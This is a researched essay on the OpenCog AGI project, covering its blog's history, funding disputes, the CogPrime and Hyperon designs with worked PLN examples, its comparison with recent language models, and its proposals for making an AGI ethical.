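# The OpenCog project blog and its writing on AGI design and ethics

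## What was the OpenCog blog, and what did it publish?

OpenCog is an open-source software project that has been trying since 2008 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across at least as wide a range of tasks as a person. Ben Goertzel, the researcher and entrepreneur who started it with colleagues, had earlier founded Webmind, a "thinking-machine company" with more than 120 employees. He then ran Novamente, which worked on question-answering in ordinary language, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a short biography from those years.

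The developers wrote about their work in public as they went, on a group blog called OpenCog Brainwave, on a wiki and in a Google Group. Goertzel's argument with other researchers over the dangers of AGI appeared on his personal blog, not on Brainwave.

### Seed money and a title

OpenCog's first funding came from Novamente, which also supplied its initial code, and from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) describes SIAI as "a non-profit research institute studying AGI safety".

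In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a post on his personal blog, Goertzel (2010) gave his account of the arrangement. He took the title of Director of Research at SIAI while the institute was helping to fund OpenCog, the only research he ever directed there. The tie weakened when Tyler Emerson handed the leadership of SIAI to Michael Vassar. The institute later decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and after a while Goertzel gave up the title because he had no SIAI research left to direct. In October 2010 he was still an adviser, and he credited the institute with getting OpenCog started.

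People at SIAI remembered it less warmly. In comments on LessWrong, a forum popular with the institute's supporters, one insider wrote that Goertzel had never drawn a salary from SIAI, had long opposed its ideas, and had received project money only because Emerson thought it a good idea. Another comment from inside the institute listed OpenCog and Goertzel's appointment among the things SIAI had done to look more credible, none of which had changed anything. These accounts differ more in tone than in substance, and neither describes Goertzel as running the institute's own research.

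For a year or two, though, the connection mattered in practice. In 2009, Google accepted SIAI for the second time as a mentoring organisation in Summer of Code, which pays students to write open-source software, so OpenCog's students came in under the institute's name. Open Hub, which tracks open-source projects and collects their news, still lists the announcement.

### A blog, a wiki and a mailing list

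The idea of a blog came from David Hart, one of the developers. Hart, in *OpenCog Planet Blog*, a message to the developers' mailing list on 7 April 2008, proposed a group blog with one or two posts a day on development, design ideas and announcements. He expected most of the writing to come from Joel Pitt, Linas Vepstas, Goertzel and Gustavo Gama. Pitt liked the idea, and Hart suggested opening with the names of that summer's students. By 9 April a WordPress site was ready for drafts and the target had come down a little: Hart now wanted one entry a day on average, which he thought five people could manage at one entry a week each. (Five a week is not one a day, but nobody on the list seems to have minded.)

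He had hoped to launch in the week of 21 April. On 1 May he set a new date of 5 May, and Hart told the list that Pitt had "generously committed" to two posts a week, drawn from his daily progress reports. No one else had promised anything. On 5 May Hart made a last call for contributions to the opening entries. The opening post was also to appear on SIAI's blog, at Goertzel's request.

Hart's messages also show what each outlet was for. The blog was meant to carry news and ideas to people who were not writing code. The Google Group was for general discussion, but many people found it too noisy, so Hart added an announcements-only list. Day-to-day development took place on the invite-only developers' list, which had a public archive, and Goertzel agreed that the daily progress reports should go there too.

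The wiki held the documentation. Goertzel (2008) planned to start by filling it with material from Novamente's existing documents. Pitt (2008), who was moving pages over from Novamente's wiki, said this mattered because volunteers would give up before contributing anything if the concepts were too hard to learn. Hart, in *10 wiki pages*, asked the developers to improve the ten most important pages so that a philanthropist or investor could get an accurate idea of the project in a few minutes. That summer Goertzel published OpenCogPrime (later CogPrime), a book-length design for an AGI, on the wiki, and from September he led weekly chat sessions that went through it chapter by chapter.

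Posts to the Google Group ranged from speculation to technical help. In *Speculation/musing*, Goertzel (2017) wondered about rebuilding some of the tools in another programming language. In *Pattern Mining and memory issues*, Geisweiller (2018) told a user which setting to switch off so that a large data file would load.

### What the developers wrote about

Open Hub's news feed is the most convenient sample of the blog's early years, but it gives only rough ages for its items, so most dates below are approximate. It also mixes Brainwave posts with posts from other blogs. A good part of the feed for summer 2008 is a student's diary of building a graphical interface, and it also includes Goertzel's personal posts on China, Mark Twain and quantum gravity. These posts are signed, but most others are not, and at least one unsigned item, a note from someone leaving for the Burning Man festival,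 clearly comes from a personal blog. Unsigned posts about OpenCog's code probably come from Brainwave, but this isn't certain.

Most of the blog is about engineering. A run of posts from spring and summer 2008 covers attention allocation, the method by which OpenCog decides which items in its memory get processing time. Their author was almost certainly Pitt, who was writing to the developers' list about the same code that April. The method works like a small economy. On each cycle the software gives "wages" to the items in use and takes "rent" from all items that hold importance, so items left idle long enough drift towards being forgotten. Other posts from those months include the announcement of a command shell for editing OpenCog's data by hand and complaints about "crunch time" before the first release.

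Language was the blog's most consistent subject. In late summer 2008, one developer reported fixing the grammar rules so that "John is altogether amazingly quick" would parse. Open Hub lists a prototype chatbot by early 2009 that could take in simple statements and answer simple questions. A weekend's comparison of OpenCog's own language software with Stanford University's parser followed later that year. By about the start of 2010, a virtual pet could answer questions about where objects were in relation to each other. A new parser appeared in about early 2013, and its developer hoped to combine it with machine learning so that the software could learn languages by itself.

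Around the start of 2012, the blog's focus shifted to MOSES, OpenCog's program learner. Given a table of inputs and a column of outputs, MOSES searches for the simplest program that reproduces the outputs. A developer who had been trying to speed it up reported that optimisation algorithms don't always behave as expected.

Some of the most concrete reports covered student projects, and Goertzel wrote one for a wider public on the Google Open Source Blog. *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) describes the work of 11 students on OpenCog and a sister project in bioinformatics. His favourite project was by Filip Maric, who replaced the core of an English parser with a solver for logical constraints. The solver found the best readings of a sentence faster than the old method.

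The blog also published unusually candid status reports. One from autumn 2009 said that OpenCog had been quieter than usual because some of the main developers had to spend time on other paid work, and it linked to a donations page. Another, from mid-2011, began by acknowledging how long it had been since the last one.

Brainwave published few essays and little sustained writing on AI safety. Of ten consecutive items in the feed between about August 2011 and early 2014, nine concern code, methods or progress. The tenth argues that a conscious computer might not be hard to build, because it would need only an accurate internal model of its own thinking that it could think about and control. The previous batch on Open Hub includes a piece from about early 2010 on how a system that reasons from experience could pick up racist or sexist generalisations, and another on how to license a business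 built on open-source AI. In mid-2009 an author whose work SIAI had once funded discussed a friend's question about the institute's aim of keeping a self-improving AI friendly.

The pace had also fallen far by 2011 to 2014. Those ten items average about one every three months, whereas Hart had hoped for one a day.

### Money and missing code

OpenCog was short of money throughout. In another post on his personal blog in October 2010, Goertzel (2010) wrote that OpenCog had the software framework and the people to build a "virtual toddler", and lacked only the funds. After SIAI and Novamente, the main backers were Google, the Hong Kong government and the robot maker Hanson Robotics. In *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong* (*South China Morning Post*, 2026), Mycroft reported that the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein also committed at least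 US$113,000, which helped Goertzel secure at least HK$8.9 million of the Hong Kong grants. The newspaper found no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes, and Goertzel wrote in *Goertzel vs Epstein* that he deeply regretted dealing with Epstein.

The shortage of money is relevant to a more serious complaint, that OpenCog was open in name only. The P2P Foundation's *Open Cognition Project* quotes a wiki passage that commits the project to "a highly-inclusive approach to contributions" and free software licences. But in about 2011 a commenter on *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, a LessWrong post about whether to donate to OpenCog, said that he had tried to contribute and found huge components missing. He wrote that these were proprietary parts of Novamente's system, that Goertzel was withholding them until somebody paid him, and that a programmer could neither compile nor run the code without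 them.

A developer who introduced himself as one of OpenCog's leaders called this spurious. He replied that the wiki had detailed instructions for compiling, and that the team had released all the major features as it cleaned them up during 2008 and 2009. He conceded that some features existed only in Novamente's code. Programmers had written those in a hurry for commercial contracts, he said, and rewriting them would be easier than tidying them for release. The critic replied that he had downloaded the code in November 2009, when it still contained comments that pieces were missing because Novamente had not yet released them. Both men softened after that, and the developer apologised for his tone.

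The other evidence suggests that each of them was partly right. PLN, the reasoning system at the centre of Goertzel's plans, did begin as proprietary code, and in his 2008 report for Google, Goertzel praised a student and Pitt for their progress in porting it. Pitt was running simple PLN inferences inside OpenCog by late 2008, and around early 2010 another developer, Jared Wigmore, described a new, more general version of one of its inference procedures. So parts were missing for a time, but the charge that nobody could run anything looks wrong. A newcomer who downloaded the code in 2009 would have had trouble telling whether someone was withholding a missing part or nobody had yet found time to port it. One of the developers admitted in the same thread that most of them could work on OpenCog only through loosely related contracts that did not always advance it.

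### The last posts

The blog kept publishing after early 2014, although the newest item in Open Hub's feed dates from about then. The feed missed the later posts, perhaps because the blog had moved to a new address.

*Value Flows* (Vepstas, 2020), published on Brainwave on 8 April 2020, explained a change to the AtomSpace, the shared memory in which OpenCog stores knowledge as a graph of nodes and links. The software can search this graph quickly because it keeps indexes of which node connects to which, but every change to the graph means updating the indexes. OpenCog therefore keeps fast-changing data in a small table attached to each node or link, so no index has to change when, for example, a rain gauge goes from 0.2 to 0.3. The new feature let a programmer attach a formula to an entry in this table, so that looking up the runoff in Austin would first recompute it from the current rainfall.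 Vepstas acknowledged that one lookup could set off an endless simulation of the weather, because rain runs off, evaporates and falls again. He asked for help at the end of the post, and again when he forwarded it to the Google Group.

The blog published two more posts in June 2021, "Everything is a Network" on the 10th and *"Wave function collapse" for procedural generation* (Vepstas, 2021) on the 14th. The second describes a way to generate sentences using the grammar of OpenCog's parser, which treats each word as a jigsaw piece whose tabs and slots determine what can stand to its left and right. A program can build a sentence by filling gaps with any pieces that fit, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Vepstas proposed choosing which gap to fill next with a method borrowed from a computer graphics algorithm. For each gap, the program computes the entropy S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,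 where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th piece that could go there. It then fills the gap with the lowest S, which is roughly the one with the least uncertainty about which piece to use. Vepstas had no working code yet, and he noted that sentences complicate the method because placing a word can open new gaps, unlike placing a block in a grid.

This is the latest known Brainwave post, though a later one may exist. When Vepstas forwarded it, he mentioned that images were not showing and that readers could leave comments but not see them. The project had no active system administrator for the site. The blog's address also stopped working at least once, though the date is unclear, and a reader asked Vepstas on GitHub to repair it.

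The other outlets lasted at least as long. In the same week of June 2021, Goertzel (2021) used the Google Group to question a newcomer's mathematical definition of a robust intelligent agent. An OpenCog forum, possibly the same group, advertised a discussion he was to lead in March 2022. Someone was still updating the wiki too, since a later copy of its front page, OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, mentions a chat network that did not exist before May 2021. The page also warns that many, perhaps most, of the wiki's pages are obsolete. On GitHub, OpenCog described the AtomSpace as active and supported as of 2025, below a request for volunteers that listed Vepstas as the contact.

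## What machine did OpenCog's authors describe, and what replaced it?

The AtomSpace began as the planned memory for a complete thinking machine, which Goertzel (2012) described in *CogPrime*, an overview on the project's wiki. He expected the finished system to reach roughly human-level intelligence, and perhaps pass it, after controlling a body for some time in a rich enough world. The long version, *Engineering General Intelligence*, came out in 2014 as two volumes totaling more than 1,000 pages.

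OpenCog is the software, and CogPrime is one design that people could build with it. CogPrime borrows from psychology but is not an attempt to copy the brain. By 2017 Goertzel was calling the design PrimeAGI, and Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) admit in *OpenCog Hyperon* that the CogPrime name never really caught on.

Behind it is a philosophy that Goertzel calls patternism, in which a mind is a collection of patterns that finds further patterns in itself and in the world. A pattern in some object X is a simpler thing P that produces X, or something close to it. He gives this a number:

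intensity = (1 − d(F(P), X) / c(X)) × (c(X) − c(P)) / c(X), or zero if that comes out negative

Here F(P) is what P produces, d is its distance from X, and c measures complexity. If a 250-bit program exactly reproduces a 1,000-bit image, the distance is zero and the intensity is 750/1,000, or 0.75. A program as long as the image has an intensity of zero. Goertzel says readers need not accept the philosophy, but he wanted every learning method in CogPrime to favour simple answers in this way.

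### How the parts fit together

One task Goertzel set for the system shows what each part was for. A character in a game world like Minecraft watches somebody build steps to reach a high object. Later it wants to reach a high object itself but has nothing to build steps from, so it has to find another way, such as making a ladder or asking someone tall for help.

Perception comes first and adds what the character sees to the AtomSpace, a graph whose nodes and links are called "Atoms". A link can join any number of nodes and can point at other links, so the system can store a statement about another statement. Raw images and muscle movements fit badly into such a graph, so Goertzel wanted a separate neural network to handle them and pass its results up to the graph.

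PLN (Probabilistic Logic Networks) then reasons about what is in the graph. Steps raised the other character, height brought the object within reach, and a ladder also gives height, so a ladder might work.

Besides knowing this, the character needs a procedure for building a ladder, which CogPrime represents as a small program. MOSES finds such programs by a kind of evolution. It scores a population of candidates, uses statistics to identify what the good ones have in common, and generates new candidates from that. For simpler problems, CogPrime uses a search that takes less computation and improves one program at a time. The character can also test actions in an internal simulation before it moves.

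Attention allocation, or ECAN, limits how much processor time and memory all this uses. The wages and rents described on the blog come in two currencies, one for processor time and one for staying in memory. Atoms pass some of their importance to the Atoms they connect to, so when the system sees steps, the Atom for ladders can gain importance too. Atoms whose importance is above a threshold make up the system's working memory.

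Goals are Atoms too. People supply the top-level goals and the system breaks them into subgoals. PLN estimates how likely each available action is to achieve a goal in the current situation, and the system picks actions that look promising. Goertzel's ethical hopes also depended on this goal system. He didn't want every process to serve a goal, though. Some form new concepts and connections without any particular aim, and these can help with later goals, just as a child who has played idly with blocks will be better at building something when asked.

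### A PLN inference, worked through

PLN attaches two numbers to a statement. Strength is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Confidence reflects the amount of evidence. For n observations it is n/(n+k), where the constant k sets how quickly confidence rises with evidence. Two statements might both have a strength of 0.8, but if k is 10, the one based on 5 observations has a confidence of 0.33 and the one based on 990 has a confidence of 0.99.

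Reasoning means combining such statements. Suppose PLN knows how many As are Bs and how many Bs are Cs, and wants to know how many As are Cs. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024), which compares PLN with a rival reasoning system, describes the standard rule as resting on an assumption that A and C are independent within B. In other words, once you know that something is a B, finding out that it is also an A tells you nothing more about whether it is a C. If the same holds for things that are not Bs, ordinary probability theory gives:

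P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + (1 − P(B|A)) × (P(C) − P(B) × P(C|B)) / (1 − P(B))

The first term covers the As that are Bs, and the second covers the rest. If P(B) = 0.5, P(C) = 0.4, P(C|B) = 0.6 and P(B|A) = 0.8, the As that are Bs contribute 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Among things that are not Bs, the share of Cs is (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6) / 0.5 = 0.2. A fifth of the As are not Bs, so they contribute 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Adding the two terms gives P(C|A) = 0.52.

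The assumption is easy to break. If all penguins are birds and 90% of birds fly, the rule gives the false conclusion that 90% of penguins fly. Only direct evidence about penguins will correct it. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* concedes that the assumption is crude but argues that other probabilistic methods make similar or worse ones. It also gives an alternative rule with a different assumption, based on the geometry of concepts. PLN handles induction, which generalises from examples, by reversing one of the premises with Bayes' rule and then applying deduction.

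### The bet on synergy

Goertzel did not think any one of these methods would scale up to general intelligence. PLN has too many possible chains of inference to try, and MOSES has too many possible programs. He hoped to solve this through cognitive synergy, the idea that methods sharing a memory can help each other when one gets stuck. If PLN stalls, MOSES might find a program that covers the gap, or ECAN might pick out the few facts that matter. For this to work, each method has to interpret the others' partial results without slowing the whole system down. He thought AI had failed so far largely because nobody had put the pieces together in the right way.

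Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues call this a hypothesis in *Cognitive synergy between procedural and declarative learning*. Goertzel tried to make it precise in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), which defines what it means for a process to be stuck and ties synergy to an inequality. Roughly, there is synergy if translating a problem into another method's terms, working on it there and translating it back takes less effort than continuing with the original method alone.

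An obvious test of this is to give the system a range of tasks and a fixed amount of computing, once with the methods sharing intermediate results and once with each working alone. If Goertzel is right, the first version should solve problems that the second can't, and its lead should grow as the tasks become harder and more varied. Even then, synergy between two methods would be far from human-level intelligence. No published comparison of this kind is known for CogPrime, and in 2023 Goertzel and colleagues still described particular synergies as "suspected to be critical".

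A poor result might not settle much about the design either. In a May 2026 Substack post, *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel wrote that the big benefit of such a design comes only when all the parts work together effectively. If so, its supporters can always blame a partial system's disappointing results on the missing parts.

### What Vepstas argued on the blog

Vepstas, the AtomSpace's harshest critic, also wrote the best defence of it on Brainwave. *Why Hypergraphs?* starts from the deduction that if Binky is a cat and cats are animals, then Binky is an animal. On a graph, this means drawing a third arrow wherever two "is a" arrows meet end to end. Vepstas wanted software that could learn such rules by itself, so it had to store rules in the same form as facts. But such a rule is an arrow from one whole graph to another, and arrows in an ordinary graph only join points.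 A hypergraph, as he used the term, also allows arrows between graphs. Facts, grammar and programs could then be stored together, and a learning algorithm could work on any of them.

As far as he knew, only OpenCog worked this way. The implementation was, in his words, "slow and inefficient, over-complicated, badly architected", and it ran on a single thread and didn't scale. Almost nobody realised that the AtomSpace was a programming language, and it had no easy syntax for writing programs. He guessed that it would run logic programs more slowly than the worst commercial product of 1986 did on a PC of that year.

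His other big argument was that symbolic AI and neural networks are variants of the same thing. He made it in an October 2018 blog post, "Symbolic and Neural Nets: Two Sides of the Same Coin", and repeated it on mailing lists. In a 2019 thread, *Some thoughts about Symbols and Symbol Nets*, he pointed out that both are networks, differing mainly in how they represent connections and set the weights on them. He thought symbolic logic was too rigid because it allows only true or false. He also thought it was a mistake for neural networks, which allow fractions, to force everything into vectors.

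Vepstas (2021), in a message to the Google Group, gave an example of how to combine them. It starts with a huge, mostly empty table that records which words can appear in which grammatical settings. The table splits into three smaller ones, M = L × D × R. L sorts words into classes such as nouns, R groups the settings, and D records which classes go with which groups. L and R are mostly empty, which suits Bayesian methods, while D is small and full, which suits a neural network. He wrote "Who knows?" about whether one of his proposals would improve on ordinary neural networks. He was stalled because there were too many promising directions for one person to explore. He also complained that Goertzel kept calling the ideas obvious and trivial, and asked why, if so, nobody had published anything on them.

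### What actually ran

Goertzel had designed much more of OpenCog than was running. In a 2015 post on his personal blog, *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs*, he described OpenCog as "a comprehensive design plus a partial implementation".

The best demonstrations were virtual dogs, which an OpenCog variant controlled in 2007 and 2008. They learned tricks by imitation and reward, remembered what they had explored, and answered questions in English. Goertzel said they were nowhere near as intelligent as real dogs. In 2009 and 2010 the team connected OpenCog to a small humanoid robot, using a method he called extremely simplistic. Businesses used MOSES on genetic, financial and marketing data, and PLN worked with OpenCog's language software to suggest biological hypotheses from research paper abstracts. These are real uses, but using MOSES on its own doesn't test synergy.

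Building steps and ladders was still a goal in 2012. The system's language abilities also fell well short of the design, which called for it to learn English from experience. It relied instead on rules and statistical tools that people had built, and in 2013 its sentence generator could produce only simple sentences. A post from about that time in Open Hub's feed offers new thought experiments on PLN, with a warning that its author had neither tested them nor worked out the mathematics.

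By 2021, OpenCog's developers had moved the most useful parts of the main code repository elsewhere, and some of what remained would not compile. The repository's introduction now compares it to a laboratory full of equipment "from well-polished to mostly-broken" and says that it is very far from AGI. The introduction also mentions a later project, ROCCA, which is the closest thing to the old game-world plan. ROCCA combines PLN with a pattern-finding tool and runs in Minecraft.

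### Starting again with Hyperon

By about 2020 several OpenCog developers wanted to rebuild the system almost from scratch. According to Goertzel and colleagues, the two main reasons were that the old code didn't scale and that people found it hard to use. Vepstas had written much the same. In one experiment, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected OpenCog to Torch, a library for neural networks, and OpenCog was so much slower that it slowed the combined system down. After working on the theory during the pandemic, Goertzel had also come to believe that a few basic operations on graphs could express all his main algorithms, so speeding up those operations would speed up all the algorithms.

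The new system is called Hyperon, and its biggest novelty is a programming language, MeTTa. Goertzel had long advised against developing a new language because he had seen researchers set out to build AGI and spend 30 years on a language. He says this case is different because the team already had prototypes and knew what it needed.

MeTTa stores programs and facts together in the AtomSpace. In one of Potapov's examples, the program contains the facts that Fritz croaks and eats flies, a rule that anything that does both is a frog, and a rule that frogs are green. When asked whether Fritz is green, MeTTa returns "True", as most languages could. When asked for something green, it works backwards to Fritz. The program has no facts about Sam, so when asked whether Sam is green, MeTTa returns the unfinished question of whether Sam croaks and eats flies, rather than "False".

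A MeTTa program can also look up and rewrite its own rules while it runs, an ability Vepstas had wanted in a system that learns. The old software, now called OpenCog Classic, already did some of this, but through a pattern matcher that had accumulated programming features. Hyperon has a simpler matcher with the MeTTa language built around it.

This flexibility causes problems. Adam Vandervorst, one of the developers, warns that such a general language needs much better documentation and editing tools before many people can use it. One program stopped working when a later version of MeTTa gave a special meaning to the comma, which the programmer had used to mean a pair.

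The AtomSpace has also changed, from a single store to one of several kinds of "space" that programs can query in the same way. A space can be spread over many machines, or it can be a neural network that programs query like a database. The team tested a distributed version on five servers with 300 million Atoms and called the response times encouraging, but did not report them. Like that test, the other performance figure from 2023 measures infrastructure, not intelligence. It is about 1,000 transactions per second for each processor, on a network that was to run translated MeTTa programs.

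SingularityNET, the organisation Goertzel founded in 2017, develops Hyperon and was meant to provide a market for it. Developers publish AI services on its platform and earn tokens when people use them. Under the 2023 plan, each piece of a large Hyperon system would become an agent on this network, and the pieces could run on computers with different owners. Related projects would provide the computing power and secure messaging. Goertzel likes this plan partly because no single party could control a powerful AGI. Hyperon does not need this network, and his team says it would run perfectly well on ordinary servers.

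OpenCog's GitHub page lists the old PLN, attention allocation and MOSES components under "fossils". It describes them as educational and fun, but says they "turned out to be unworkable" and are no longer developed. Yet in May 2026 Goertzel listed PLN and ECAN among the ingredients he had ready for AGI. He may have meant new versions for Hyperon, since Potapov had planned to rewrite PLN, MOSES and ECAN in MeTTa, but it is unclear whether the new versions avoid whatever made the old ones unworkable.

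The newest software Goertzel named in that post was OmegaClaw, an agent that adds Hyperon's memory and reasoning to a language model, and FabricPC, a framework for training neural networks by a nonstandard method. He wrote of "a string of breakthroughs" with OmegaClaw but gave no test results for either. No benchmark score for a complete Hyperon system is known.

### Have language models hit a wall?

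Goertzel has never thought that large language models would become AGI by themselves. In 2023 he and colleagues argued that these models mostly recycle their training data, and so struggle with the long chains of reasoning needed to do research or prove new theorems. They saw a language model as a useful component of Hyperon, but not a central one. Potapov added that a language model asked to play chess would at best call a chess program, without understanding the position on the board.

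In his May 2026 post, Goertzel went further and declared the age of scaling over. He wrote that the gains from extra computing had "flattened measurably" over the last two generations of models, with ten times the computing now bringing roughly a twofold improvement on benchmarks. He also cited the departure of senior researchers from the big laboratories and the enormous cost of their data centres. He thought human-level AGI could still arrive in 12 to 18 months, though it could easily take 36 to 48. He also used the post to recruit executives, researchers and investors for OpenBGI, a new organisation with a foundation to govern the open-source code and a company to sell products built on it.

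He gives no source for the tenfold and twofold figures. He also doesn't say how much improvement ten times the computing used to produce, and without that nobody can tell whether the gains have flattened.

Language models' results since then make his broader argument look weak. In September 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, the AGI Society, which is behind the conference series that Goertzel leads, compared the model with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up. This test puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal, learn how things behave, and plan. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its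 reasoning from one request to the next, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than a typical human. It also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. That same month OpenAI published a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI says that a stronger, unreleased model produced the proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it.

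This is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't produce important theorems or keep track of an unfamiliar situation. It doesn't refute Goertzel's narrower point about computing, because a high score doesn't measure how much computing was used to reach it. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% also supports him a little, since he has always said that memory matters. But letting the model keep its own notes closed that gap, and such notes are much simpler than an AtomSpace.

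None of this proves that Astra is AGI. AGI Society notes that there is no generally accepted test, and that nobody has tried Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, also cautions that even a perfect score would not be proof. Goertzel's forecast is still open too. His shorter range ends in November 2027 and his longer one in May 2030, and the kind of system he expected to stall might reach AGI in time to make him right about the date.

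## How did they propose to make such a machine ethical?

The project's fullest answer appeared in an online journal, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and not on Brainwave. There Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, proposed measures that would make an AGI more likely to treat people well. "Friendly" was the word that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of SIAI, had chosen for AI that acts for the benefit of humans. In brief, the nine measures are:

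1. Build in the ability to learn ethics in several ways at once.
2. Teach the system through rich interaction, at a level that suits its stage of development.
3. Give it a stable hierarchy of goals.
4. Keep early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.
5. Connect the system tightly to the "global brain" of people, computers and the internet.
6. Help people with opposing views to reach deep agreement.
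7. Create a community of AGIs that support each other.
8. Let AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics advance together.
9. Build advanced AGI sooner, not later.

Goertzel and Pitt aimed only to improve the odds that an AGI would be ethical, because they thought a guarantee was probably impossible. Proving that an AGI will stay Friendly would require large advances in mathematics and an exact definition of Friendliness, and philosophers have long struggled to formalise human morality. If the proof depended on the AGI's surroundings, it would also require a formal model of the physical world.

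Yudkowsky answered the last point in a passage that Goertzel (2010) quoted in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, a post on his personal blog. Yudkowsky said that the proof would cover only what happens inside the processor. It would show that the AI tries to maximise its goal given its beliefs, and that it continues to do so as it rewrites itself. That is a narrower claim to prove, but somebody still has to write down the right goal.

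Goertzel and Pitt also thought it impossible to estimate how much their nine measures together would reduce the risk.

### Teaching a machine right from wrong

The first measure would let an AGI draw on several kinds of memory to behave well, as people do. Suppose an OpenCog game character snatches a tool from another player. Its memory for events would store the scene and the teacher's disapproval. Its perception system would recognise the other player's distress and retrieve what it had stored about that emotion, a little like mirror neurons in people. PLN, the reasoning system, could apply a stated rule about fairness. If asking first had worked before, the small program for asking could be adapted into new ones. Attention allocation would learn when such considerations matter, and the goal system would have to determine whether getting the tool justified taking it.

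Goertzel and Pitt expected learned habits of attention to fade slowly, so a character that had picked up good habits might resist bad ones. Bad habits learned early would be hard to correct for the same reason.

The teaching was to follow stages that Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj had described in 2008. A pre-ethical system has no consistent regard for others. At the conventional stage it grasps fairness and the Golden Rule, and at the mature stage it can reason about principles and extend its empathy to people unlike itself. The "enlightened" stage adds humility about its own moral intuitions and compassion for all sentient beings. A system that hasn't yet learned to share with its peers would learn little from a lecture on justice. Teachers would have to visibly follow their own principles and explain their rewards and reprimands. Human players were to teach OpenCog's characters this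 way in a shared game world.

Goertzel seems to have kept this view. Liron Shapira, who later debated him about the dangers of AI, titled one part of their conversation "Ben: Alignment Is Just Good Parenting".

In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues reported that language models were better than most individuals at predicting what highly ethical people would do, so part of the job may be easier than he had expected. They suggested giving Hyperon such a model as a "brain lobe" that would judge each action before the system took it. PLN would check the model's answers, because people can trick language models into misreading a situation. Goertzel concluded that humans mostly know what is right but put themselves or their tribe first. The experiments tested only prediction, so they don't show whether an AGI with this knowledge would act on it.

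### How experience could make it prejudiced

In a Brainwave post on racist and sexist generalisations, a writer whom Open Hub does not name wanted to explain how these "might come about from embodied experience and probabilistic reasoning" and how to protect against them.

PLN's confidence formula, n/(n+k), illustrates the problem. Suppose k is 10 and a robot has met three members of some group, all of them rude. The statement that members of the group are rude gets a strength of 1, but a confidence of only 3/13, or about 0.23. A system that ignores confidence will be certain that the next member will be rude. A system that takes confidence into account would rely mostly on what it knows about people in general. If 10% of people are rude, and the robot gives this figure a weight of 10/13 and its own three encounters a weight of 3/13, it will put the chance that the next member is rude at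 about 31%.

Confidence protects only against generalising from small samples. If the robot meets members of the group only at a complaints desk, and 300 of them are rude, its confidence rises to 300/310, or about 0.97, and the generalisation is as unfair as before. Also, a robot that starts avoiding the group after three encounters will never collect the evidence that would correct its generalisation.

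### Goals that stay put

Goertzel and Pitt wanted to imitate human memory but not human motivation. People drop goals, pursue conflicting ones and misjudge what they want, and they often abuse unchecked power. Nobody could easily predict how a humanlike motivational system would behave with far greater intelligence and without a human body or childhood. So Goertzel and Pitt favoured OpenCog's explicit top goals. They would define each goal through a network of related concepts, so that deleting the goal would leave much of its influence in place. The system would also have the goal of understanding its other goals better, and would try to balance them when they conflicted.

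The software they were running was built for much more modest goals. Its characters used a model of motivation by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, with demands such as energy, certainty (which makes a character explore) and affiliation (which makes it seek company). Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that they had not chosen these demands to promote friendliness and were mainly studying how the demands interact. This work, which did not address ethics, was the closest they came to trying any of the nine measures in software.

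### Whose values?

A stable goal is only useful if it is a good one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AGI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were. In his example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he is protecting others. A machine that could read Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. It therefore doesn't count the murder as part of what Fred wants.

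In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, another post on his personal blog, Goertzel (2010) retold the story as one about a marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie, but the machine finds that she reminds him of his mother and that an idealised Fred would not marry her. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that overruled him in this way. He also doubted that there is only one idealised Fred, since Fred could develop in many directions.

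His alternative starts from people's actual goals and beliefs. He called a set of these a "gobs". The method searches for a single gobs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to everyone's gobses, and evidence for its beliefs.

In another example, from Goertzel and Pitt, Bob wants to kill all Martians but aspires to be nonviolent. Yudkowsky's method would discard the wish because of Bob's aspiration, whereas Goertzel's would discard it because few people share it and it doesn't fit a compact, consistent set of human values. Goertzel's method might therefore keep a hatred that most people shared. Goertzel accepted that it would probably take on more of humanity's bad side, but he preferred it because people would still outgrow their faults for themselves, and the AGI's values could change along with theirs.

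He also had some experimental evidence against improving beliefs step by step. When he used PLN to repair an inconsistent set of beliefs one at a time, the result was sometimes very different from the original set, even though a consistent set much closer to the original existed. He noted that this procedure is not quite what Yudkowsky proposed.

The result of Goertzel's own method depends on many settings, such as how to average people's views and how to weigh the four criteria. He called this a feature and expected different groups to favour different settings, so people would still argue about values by arguing about the settings. One reader, Ed Porter, pointed out that a minority's strong wish should sometimes outweigh a majority's weaker one, and asked for more detail on how the method would weigh the importance of goals. Goertzel thought a prototype with simple OpenCog agents was already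 possible in 2010, but there is no sign that anyone built one.

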